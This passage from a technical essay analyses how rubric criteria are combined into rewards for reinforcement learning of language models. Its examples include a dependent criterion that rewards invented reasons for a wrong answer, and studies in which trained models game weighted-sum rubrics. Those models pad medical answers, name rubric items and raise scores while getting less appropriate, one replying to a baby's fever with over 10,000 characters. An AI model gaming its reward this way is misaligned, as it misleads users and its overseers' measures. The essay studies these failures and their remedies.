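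$$(x_1,x_2)\sim(y_1,y_2)\ \text{and}\ (y_1,z_2)\sim(z_1,x_2)\ \Rightarrow\ (x_1,z_2)\sim(z_1,y_2)$$

Here $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". If values are additive, each of these statements is an equation. Adding the first two equations and cancelling the terms common to both sides then gives the third.

Yes-or-no criteria break solvability, because nothing lies between met and unmet. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that independence alone guarantees a sum only if at least three criteria have solvable scales. Otherwise preferences have to pass further tests, called cancellation conditions. Suppose someone has these preferences about which of five criteria an answer meets:

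- 1 and 3 rather than 4 alone
- 1 and 4 rather than 2 and 3
- 3 and 4 rather than 1 and 5
- 2 and 5 rather than 1, 3 and 4

If weights represented these preferences, each line would be an inequality between sums of weights, and the preferred sides would have a larger total than the other sides. But both totals are $2w_1+w_2+2w_3+2w_4+w_5$, so no weights fit. The four preferences are still compatible with mutual preferential independence. Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 make all four pairs tie, and one can break the ties in the directions listed and rank all the other combinations without violating independence.

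Bouyssou and Pirlot show the same failure using two criteria with three levels each. No fixed number of cancellation conditions is enough for rubrics of every size, but a linear program can check whether any weights fit a given list of preferences.

Even when a sum exists, the theorem guarantees only that it puts the responses in the right order. If a total $V$ ranks them correctly, so does $e^V$, which is a product rather than a sum. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticises papers that justify an additive function by mutual preferential independence and leave out the assumptions about strength of preference.

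The strength of a preference matters in GRPO, which trains on the distances between scores. Three responses with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the reward is $e^V$ instead of the total $V$, they get −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37. The ranking is the same, but the middle response now has a negative advantage, so training discourages it.

### Worthless or harmful

These are the four combinations of C1 and C2, from best to worst, with the other criteria equal:

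| Answer | C1 | C2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, with a detailed reason | 1 | 1 | $w_1+w_2$ |
| Canberra, without a reason | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |
| Sydney, without a reason | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney, with an invented reason | 0 | 1 | $w_2$ |

The first answer ranks above the second only if $w_2$ is positive, and the third ranks above the fourth only if $w_2$ is negative, so no set of weights can produce both rankings. A more complex formula also fails if meeting a criterion can never lower the score, because the answer with the invented reason then scores at least as high as the one with no reason.

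In a milder case, an invented reason is worthless but harmless, so the last two answers tie. The sum still can't be exactly right, because $w_2$ would have to be both positive and zero. But if $w_1 > w_2 > 0$, the sum's only mistake among these four answers is to break the tie.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call preferences weakly separable if changing the other criteria can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. A formula in which meeting a criterion never lowers the score can represent such preferences. Here, the four answers score 1, 0.7, 0 and 0 under $0.7s_1+0.3s_1s_2$.

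Making $w_2$ small doesn't help in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the policy doesn't know the capital, and all 16 of its responses say Sydney. Half of them invent a reason, and they are otherwise equal. The scores then differ only by $w_2$, so after the division, the responses with an invented reason get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether $w_2$ is 0.3 or 0.003. Training therefore rewards the policy for inventing reasons on exactly the questions it can't answer.

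### Questions that reveal dependence

An analyst can detect both cases by asking the same question at each level of the other criterion:

1. An answer names Canberra. Is it better with a detailed reason or without one?
2. An answer says Sydney. Is it better with a detailed reason or without one?

If the person answers "with" and then "without", C2 is harmful when C1 fails. If the second answer is instead "it makes no difference", C2 has no value when C1 fails. If both answers are "with", the analyst can then ask about trade-offs, again for each city, by asking whether the person would rather keep the reason or the friendly tone.

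These questions are about how much a criterion is worth, not whether it is met. A judge can correctly tick C2 for an answer about Sydney without checking the city, but the value of that tick depends on the city.

Checking every group would take a long time, since five criteria form 30 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set. Keeney cites a shortcut by the economist W. M. Gorman. If two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of the rest, so are their union, their intersection and their differences. So if four overlapping pairs (C1 with C2, C2 with C3, C3 with C4, and C4 with C5) pass the check, all 30 groups do. The result assumes continuous scales, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no criteria.

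Whether the value of one criterion depends on another is separate from whether the two are statistically correlated. Answers that name Canberra may nearly always explain the choice well, but that correlation doesn't determine how much an explanation is worth when the city is wrong. Two criteria can also depend on each other in value even if they are uncorrelated across responses.

### Discounting a criterion when its parent fails

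Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built this kind of dependence into the reward. Their name for the error is false credit propagation, which means that a criterion adds credit or a penalty although the condition that justifies it is absent. Their method, GEAR, links a "parent" criterion to each "child" whose value depends on it. A retention factor, $\lambda$, sets how much of the child's score survives if the parent fails. There are three kinds of link, shown here with examples from the instructions for the model that draws them:

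| Link | $\lambda$ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain from football | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that the potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

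The judge first gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the response meets it. A program then works from parents to children:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in Pa(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

$Pa(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$. The discounted scores $\hat q_i$ replace the original ones in the usual weighted sum. A criterion without parents keeps its score, and if every $\lambda$ is 1, the sum is the same as with the original scores.

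Suppose C1 is a strong prerequisite for C2, and an answer says Sydney and gives a detailed, invented reason. The judge's scores are $p_1=0$ and $p_2=1$, so

$$\hat q_2=1\times(0+1\times0.2)=0.2$$

Each criterion has a weight of 0.2, so C2 now adds 0.04 to the total instead of 0.2. If the judge were 60% sure that the answer named Canberra, $\hat q_2$ would be $0.6+0.4\times0.2=0.68$.

The discount can weaken further down a chain. For example, a criterion for giving dates might have C2 as its strong prerequisite. If the invented reason includes dates, the dates criterion keeps $0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.36$, which is more than the reason itself keeps. This happens because the formula treats C2's 0.2 as the probability that C2 holds. A second link, directly from C1 to the dates criterion, would lower the 0.36 to 0.072.

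This link alone also doesn't lower the score of Answer B from the original example, which gives Sydney as the answer with hardly any reasoning and so has no credit on C2 to lose. Making C1 a weak prerequisite for the three style criteria as well would lower B's total from 0.6 to 0.36, just below Answer A's 0.4.

GEAR can reduce the score for an invented reason to zero but not below it, because a failed parent criterion can only shrink its child's score towards zero. Lv and colleagues list relations that change direction among the kinds GEAR doesn't cover. A developer could work around this by adding a penalty for giving a reason and giving that penalty a zero-weight parent, "names another city", that activates it when met.

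The pregnancy example has a more serious problem if the parent criterion checks whether the response mentions the pregnancy. A response that recommends the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy then receives no penalty. An activation link makes sense when the parent describes the user's situation, but it can exempt a bad answer from a penalty when the parent checks for something the response should have mentioned.

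### Results in training

Lv and colleagues trained two small open models with GRPO on health conversations, writing tasks and legal cases. They compared the graded discount with the ordinary sum ("flat") and hard gating, which uses the same links but removes a child's score completely when a parent fails. All three methods used the same rubrics, judge and training settings. Each figure is the average rubric score on held-out prompts over three runs, in percent.

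| Model and benchmark | Flat | Hard gating | Graded discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-500 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench-500 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

The gains of 5.5 to 8.4 points over flat scoring are large compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9. Qwen3-8B judged responses during training and Qwen3-32B judged the final answers. Because both are Qwen3 models, they may share some preferences. But the gains were about as large, at 5.4 to 6.3 points, when the benchmarks' own evaluation methods replaced Qwen3-32B. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the response from the model trained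 with the graded discount in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

The final test apparently applied no discount, so the flat reward was closer to what the test measured, but it still did worse. This may be because a judge that passes a child criterion but fails its parent has often misjudged the child. Discounting the child would then remove noise as well as undeserved credit.

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the links. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy scores. Suppose an answer names Canberra, but the judge is unsure and gives C1 a score of 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.5, hard gating removes all credit for the reason. If the judge gives 0.55 instead, the reason keeps its full credit. Under the graded discount with $\lambda=0.2$, the reason keeps 56% of its credit at a score of 0.45 and 64% at 0.55.

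The problem gets worse when a criterion has more than one parent. If the judge wrongly fails 20% of the parents that a response meets, hard gating removes deserved credit from a child with one parent 20% of the time, and from a child with two parents 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. About 30% of the dependent criteria in these rubrics had more than one parent.

Hard gating is also more severe, because it treats even a weak prerequisite as absolute, but severity is probably not the main reason it did worse. In another test with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers raised every retention factor to the fourth power, which lowers 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to 0.0016. Average performance fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still above flat scoring (66.4) and hard gating (64.0). This version discounted almost as harshly as hard gating but kept the parents' graded scores, so its better result supports the noise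 explanation, although the researchers did not vary the noise directly.

Across child criteria that passed while a parent failed, the graded discount removed 96.5% of the undeserved credit or penalty that flat scoring let through. The discount still leaves at least a fifth of the credit or penalty when only a single strong prerequisite fails, so most of what it removed must have involved activation links or several failed parents.

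Both methods also reduced credit that was deserved. When the judge passed both the parent criterion and its child, the child kept an average of 27% of its score under the graded discount and 19% under hard gating. In 300 cases where people had decided whether the dependency was satisfied, the figures were 65% and 23%.

### Who draws the links

A model, Qwen3-8B, also decides which criteria depend on which. It reads the prompt and the rubric, but no responses, and gives each criterion a role, such as core requirement, optional extra or penalty. The roles limit which pairs can be linked, so an optional extra can't become a prerequisite for a core requirement. For each remaining pair, the model chooses one of the three types of link or none, and a program removes any loops. The resulting HealthBench rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links.

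Two people checked 180 of the links. They accepted 91.7% as real dependencies and judged the type correct for 87.3% of those, so about 80% of the links checked were real and had the correct type. Rewiring the links at random lowered the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B to 55.8, slightly below flat scoring. Keeping the original links but using a single retention factor for all types gave 60.4. So both the choice of links and their types seem to matter.

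The check could not reveal links that the model had missed, because the two people saw only the links it had drawn. The rubrics also came from the benchmarks, not from the judge. A judge that writes its own rubric may miss a dependence both when it writes the criteria and when it draws the links.

### Remedies from decision analysis

Analysts usually try to redefine the criteria first. They can merge C1 and C2 into one criterion with four levels, for example 0 for Sydney with an invented reason, 0.1 for Sydney without a reason, 0.7 for Canberra without a reason and 1 for Canberra with one. This works whether a reason for the wrong answer is harmful or just worthless. With the lowest and highest levels fixed at 0 and 1, someone has to set the two scores in between. Merging $m$ yes-or-no criteria requires setting $2^m-2$ scores, which is 14 for four criteria.

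A simpler method is to write the condition into the child criterion, as in "names Canberra and gives a detailed reason". Lv and colleagues tested this by writing their links into the criteria and adding up the scores as usual. The average over both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graded discount, so rewriting gave more than half of the discount's gain without a new formula. But each rewritten criterion now contains two requirements, which Aich and colleagues count as a defect, and a single verdict no longer shows which of them failed.

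Multiplicative utility, another standard remedy, is less useful here than its name suggests. It requires utility independence, which Keeney defines as preferential independence extended to gambles. The usual formula is

$$1+kU=\prod_i(1+k\,k_i\,u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ from 0 to 1, $k_i$ is the value of meeting that criterion alone, and $k$ is set so that meeting everything gives $U=1$. If $k_1=0.6$ and $k_2=0.2$, then $k$ is about 1.67. A detailed reason adds 0.4 to an answer that names Canberra and 0.2 to one that says Sydney.

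That difference would change the advantages in GRPO, but the formula can't make a reason worthless or harmful when the city is wrong. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the product ranks answers as an additive formula would. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a related method, adding up transformed rewards from several reward models to aim for responses that are good on every property at once.

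Fan and colleagues describe other nonlinear steps in rubric rewards, such as rounding each verdict to 0 or 1. These steps change each criterion's score separately, so the total is still a sum and can't make the value of one criterion depend on another either.

The Choquet integral can. It gives a value $\mu$ to every set of criteria instead of a weight to each criterion. To apply it, a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(n)}$, and computes

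$$C(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_{(i)}-s_{(i-1)}\big)\,\mu(A_{(i)}),\qquad s_{(0)}=0$$

where $A_{(i)}$ contains the criteria with the $i$-th lowest score and all higher ones.

Suppose a judge grades answers on only the city, the reason and the friendly tone. The city alone is worth 0.6, the tone alone 0.1 and the reason alone 0. City and reason together are worth 0.9, city and tone 0.7, reason and tone 0.1, and all three 1. The judge gives an answer 0.4 for the city, 0.6 for the tone and 0.9 for the reason. All three scores reach 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1. The tone and the reason both rise another 0.2 to reach 0.6, which adds 0.2 × 0.1. Only the reason rises the last 0.3 to 0.9, which adds 0.3 × 0. The total is 0.42. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 for the city, 0.1 for the tone and 0.3 for the reason would give 0.57, because it counts the reason in full even though the city is probably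 wrong.

*Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) notes that the Choquet integral can represent interactions between criteria that traditional additive models can't. In its standard form, though, it can't represent a criterion that does harm when combined with others, because adding a criterion to a set never lowers the set's value.

A full Choquet integral also needs a great many numbers. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a simpler version that keeps only individual weights and interactions between pairs of criteria. The table shows how many numbers someone has to set once the best possible score is fixed at 1.

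| Formula | For $n$ criteria | 5 criteria | 11 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $n-1$ | 4 | 10 |
| Multiplicative utility | $n$ | 5 | 11 |
| Choquet, pairs only | $n(n+1)/2-1$ | 14 | 65 |
| Choquet, full | $2^n-2$ | 30 | 2,046 |

By comparison, GEAR needs the ordinary weights, about 11 links per HealthBench rubric and three retention factors that are the same for every rubric.

The Choquet integral also compares scores across criteria, so a 0.6 for tone has to mean the same as a 0.6 for accuracy. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider this assumption much less natural for multi-criteria decisions than for decisions under uncertainty. The assumption is also doubtful for AI judges, because the gap between their scores for met and unmet criteria varies widely.

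*CHOQOLATE* learns Choquet integrals from examples, but for models that classify inputs through named concepts, not for judges. Some rubric rewards use simple interactions between criteria without calling them Choquet integrals. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a group of criteria adds its weight to the score only if the response meets all of them. For yes-or-no scores, this is a Choquet integral that gives an incomplete group no weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole weighted sum to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

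Each of these methods works only if someone first notices the dependence. To test whether a judge does, a developer could have it write a rubric and then ask it the analyst's two questions about each criterion paired with each of the others. Five criteria would take 40 short questions. If the judge answers that a reason is worthless or harmful when the city is wrong, but its rubric gives credit for the reason either way, then it can identify the dependence when asked but left it out of the rubric.

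## When easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

Compensation means making up for a failure on one criterion by success on others. Every weighted sum allows it, and people often want it. For example, a slightly less complete answer can be better if it is much shorter. Compensation does harm when minor criteria together outweigh an essential one.

Easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one even when preferential independence holds. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and cares above all that the answer names the right city. They also like answers to be organised, brief, friendly and free of typos. Each of these four qualities improves an answer whichever city it names, and the trade-offs between them never change. But for this person, all four together don't make up for the wrong city. Some sets of weights represent these preferences exactly, but the rubric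 may use different weights.

### How a longer rubric dilutes priority

With yes-or-no criteria, a weighted sum gives the first criterion absolute priority if its weight exceeds the total of all the others:

$$w_1>\sum_{i\ge 2}w_i$$

Giving the right city a weight of 5 and each of the four minor criteria a weight of 1 is enough to keep the minor criteria from making up for a wrong city, because together they add up to only 4. A curt, messy answer that says Canberra then beats the most polished answer that says Sydney.

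Now suppose a model adds six more minor criteria to the rubric, such as "uses bullet points" and "offers further help", each with a weight of 1. The minor criteria now total 10, while the city's weight is still 5. An answer that says Sydney and meets all the minor criteria therefore beats one that says Canberra and meets none, by 10 to 5. Dividing both scores by the total weight doesn't help, because it shrinks them in the same proportion. A developer has to raise the city's weight above 10, or divide a fixed total of 4 among however many minor criteria there are. Near-duplicate criteria also reduce the city's share of the total weight, even though they don't reward any new merit.

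The usual weights are far too small to give essential criteria absolute priority. Gunjal and colleagues set weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones, so four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints part of a rubric for someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. "Lists concrete urgent warning signs" has a weight of 10, and would need more than 223, the combined weight of the others, to have absolute priority.

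The unequal gaps that Fan and colleagues measured can further weaken the priority given to an essential criterion. If a judge's scores for right and wrong cities differ by only 0.2, getting the city right adds 1 point at a weight of 5. Two minor criteria with gaps of 0.9 and weights of 1 together add 1.8.

### Why training makes it worse

When a judge only ranks existing responses, the formula for combining its verdicts on each criterion may make little difference. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed how they were combined. Neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria improved evaluation consistency. Training, though, can shift the policy's responses toward whatever the formula rewards, so a kind of response that the formula wrongly favors can go from rare to common.

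If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all weights are positive, its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 adds the same amount no matter how hard the increase is to achieve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, both earn the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may lack, while the reminder takes almost none. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward encourages, not as proof of how training will turn out.

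Even if the essential criterion has absolute priority, its weight has no effect in GRPO when every response in a group misses it. Training then encourages the responses that meet most of the minor criteria, just as it can reward an invented explanation when every response says Sydney.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured what this does to medical advice. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on prompts from RubricHub, a dataset with rubrics generated by language models. Its medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each. During training, the model Doubao-mini judged each criterion, and a program computed the weighted sum.

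The researchers then scored the trained model in two ways. "Coverage" is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. "Appropriateness" is its score on a separate set of consensus criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. These check whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

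The 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In a repeat of the 4B training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

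Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, both smaller than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore lose its key advice, name a rubric item and still score higher than before.

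### Testing other explanations

The researchers tested several other causes by changing one part of the training at a time. They also kept every criterion word for word and changed only how they turned the criteria into a reward. The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4B model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging the final answers.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
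|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. A KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the untrained model, restored appropriateness only when strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

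The prompts did not cause the problem either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on RubricHub's example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, without reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score was about as high as with any of the rewards. This was the best method in the study for medical advice, though it lowered scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

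The test of new weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, about 13.5% of the total, and removed formatting and duplicate criteria. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria then had about 38% of the positive weight. The other criteria could still outweigh them, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if critical criteria always took priority.

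Part of the decline may also come from answers that suit the training judge's leniency. Doubao-mini supplied the reward throughout, and when Doubao-lite, a model from the same family, scored the final answers, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but both judged only finished answers, so their agreement only partly rules out the judge as a cause.

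In the grouped version, the judge read several of the original criteria together and gave one verdict on whether the response met them all. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points and raised coverage slightly. Giving the whole list one holistic score recovered 10.7 points. Since the criteria were the same in each case, the way they were combined must account for some of the loss.

### Groups that count only as a whole

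The paper's own remedy, ProRubric, also rewrites the groups. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, then turns each group into a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which states a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group regardless of what else the response contains.

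Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response meets positive criterion $i$ or avoids penalty $i$, and let $f_k$ be 1 if the failure clause of group $G_k$ applies. The score is then

$$S=\frac{\sum_k W_k\,(1-f_k)\prod_{i\in G_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in G_k}|w_i|$$

The formula describes what the judge should do, but in practice the judge reads each paragraph and returns a single verdict. A program only adds up the groups.

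Grouping changes how much a single criterion is worth. Suppose a group has four criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the policy meets them independently. If it meets each of the other three half of the time, meeting the fourth adds 4 × 0.5³, or 0.5, to the weighted total on average. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the fourth adds 2.9. In an ordinary sum, the fourth always adds 1. The policy therefore gains much more from completing a group than from meeting isolated criteria.

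With the 4B model, ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. With the 8B model, appropriateness was 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. ProRubric's answer about the baby's fever was half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria. But the 4B model's appropriateness score was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and the two judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved medical answers.

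One reason is that a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. In the car accident rubric, the group about recognising an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so a response that fails it can still get 75% of the maximum score from the other three groups. A group's weight is also the sum of the weights of its criteria, so a model that writes many criteria about possible diagnoses gives that group more influence.

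ProRubric also did little to protect the key advice. Deleting it lowered the reward by 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 under the weighted sum, and by only 0.8 when the original criteria were grouped. This is probably because the untrained model's answers rarely completed a group, so deleting a sentence seldom made them lose one. ProRubric changed the incentives for padding more clearly. Naming an item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8.

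ProRubric with a mild KL penalty gave a better balance, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The weighted sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7.

### Where the reversal did not appear

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. They compared the four domains by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 200 answers in each on the same general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. The last two columns show how often the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

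| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training on the weighted sum improved answers by every measure. In dialogue, answers became less appropriate, but both judges preferred the trained model overall. In science, the judges disagreed sharply because the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused.

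Rubric length can't explain this pattern. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32, yet writing improved and science got worse. The test edits don't fully explain it either. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, nearly as much as the 22.7 points in medicine. The researchers leave open why writing still improved.

### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

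Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had earlier found the same reversal and attributed it to the criteria themselves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts, also with model-written rubrics from RubricHub, and used a fairly accurate judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

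Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these rubrics put too much weight on including content and too little on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Rubric writers can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, though they can list facts that should appear. The researchers trained each model only once and describe this evidence as correlational.

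The grouping experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that missing criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the grouped version had no criteria that the weighted sum lacked. But another experiment in the paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one criterion, which requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping did. The new criterion covers much the same thing as the physicians' test. It also had the weight of an average ProRubric group, far more than a typical criterion.

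The holistic result fits both explanations. When the researchers added a needless test to an answer, its holistic score fell by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade the test. The judge seems to have applied a standard that wasn't in the rubric. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, so only the word-for-word grouping cleanly separates the two explanations.

The two causes probably work together. Without a penalty for padding, extra material doesn't lower the score, and summing the criteria lets that material make up for a missed decision. ProRubric with the added criterion reached 43.1, and holistic scoring with it reached 44.1. At least 10 of the 28 lost points are still unexplained. Both studies also used RubricHub for medicine, so their results may partly reflect how one rubric generator works.

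*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. But if every criterion is equally likely to be left out, the criteria keep the same relative influence on average, and minor ones can still outweigh an essential one.

### Masks and changing weights

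*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026) uses a mask that sets the whole score to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. This gives essential criteria absolute priority without large weights, and adding minor criteria can't dilute it. If all 16 answers in a group wrongly say Sydney, they all score 0 and provide no training signal, whereas a weighted sum would encourage the most polished wrong answer.

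The Huawei researchers used the mask to train a model on questions about images. Several leading models proposed about three criteria per question, and another step merged them. Compared with training on the final answer alone, the full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 on three sets of training data. The full method also changed how the judge checked the criteria and rescaled their scores, and no experiment removed only the mask, so the mask's share of the gain is unknown.

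Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the weighted sum but change the weights during training. For each prompt, a program estimates how fully the policy already meets each criterion, $P_i$, from 0 to 1, counting the higher-scoring responses more. Leaving out a small constant, the new weights are

$$w_i'\propto w_i\,(1-P_i)^2$$

The longer Canberra rubric gives the city a weight of 5 and each of ten minor criteria a weight of 1. If $P_i$ is 0.2 for the city and 0.9 for the rest, the city's share of the total weight rises from a third to 97%. If $P_i$ is 0.95 for the city and 0.5 for the rest, its share falls to 0.5%. The method gives priority to whatever the policy does badly, which may not be what matters most. A mistaken criterion that good answers fail would also gain weight.

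In one of their cases, a user asked the model to pretend to be a man called Tong Chi Ming who lives in the UK. A model trained with fixed weights wrote a third-person profile that scored well on detail and clarity. The new method raised the weight of writing in the first person from 37.5% to 78.2%, and the model trained this way wrote a shorter answer, introducing itself as Tong Chi Ming.

For all three models, the better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weighting, by averages of 1.4 to 2.5 points across six benchmarks. On general prompts, Qwen2.5-7B passed 47.4% of the criteria it had found hardest, compared with 39.2% under fixed weights, and its answers were a fifth shorter. Models wrote these rubrics too, and GPT-4o supplied one of the two sets of starting weights. Scores also rose on HealthBench, one of the six benchmarks. But in the medical study, the same kind of score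 rose while appropriateness fell. Huang and colleagues report no separate measure of appropriateness, so we can't tell from their results whether the method prevents this.

### Why all-or-nothing groups helped

Strict rules did worse in other experiments. Lv and colleagues found that hard gating scored below the ordinary sum. Huang and colleagues found that a reward gated on hard rules averaged 3.3 to 5.0 points below the best fixed weights.

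*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint files, gives one reason. Its researchers found that counting minor criteria only after a response had passed every critical one often failed to reward partial progress. They chose a softer rule instead, where $c$ is the average score on critical criteria and $n$ the average on minor ones:

$$S=\max\big(0,\;c-0.3\,(1-n)\big)$$

Adding minor criteria can't weaken the priority of critical ones here, because the minor criteria together never change the score by more than 0.3. Adding critical criteria can, because each one then counts for less. With three yes-or-no critical criteria, missing one lowers the score by 0.33, more than all the minor criteria are worth. With four, missing one lowers it by only 0.25, which the minor criteria can make up for.

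ProRubric's success probably did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. A version that gave each group one of four grades reached an appropriateness of 36.3, almost the same as ProRubric, and holistic scoring, which uses no groups, performed just as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that strict grouping is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

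ProRubric may also have avoided the harm of hard gating because the judge gives one verdict per group, though none of these studies tested this directly. The car accident rubric has eight criteria per group on average. Suppose the judge scored each criterion separately, wrongly failed met criteria 10% of the time, and a program multiplied the verdicts. If the errors were independent, a response that met all eight criteria would pass only 43% of the time. A judge that reads the whole paragraph makes one decision and can overlook a trivial gap.

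A policy may also exploit that leniency. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. A ProRubric group has many parts, so a policy may learn to meet only most of them and still get full credit.

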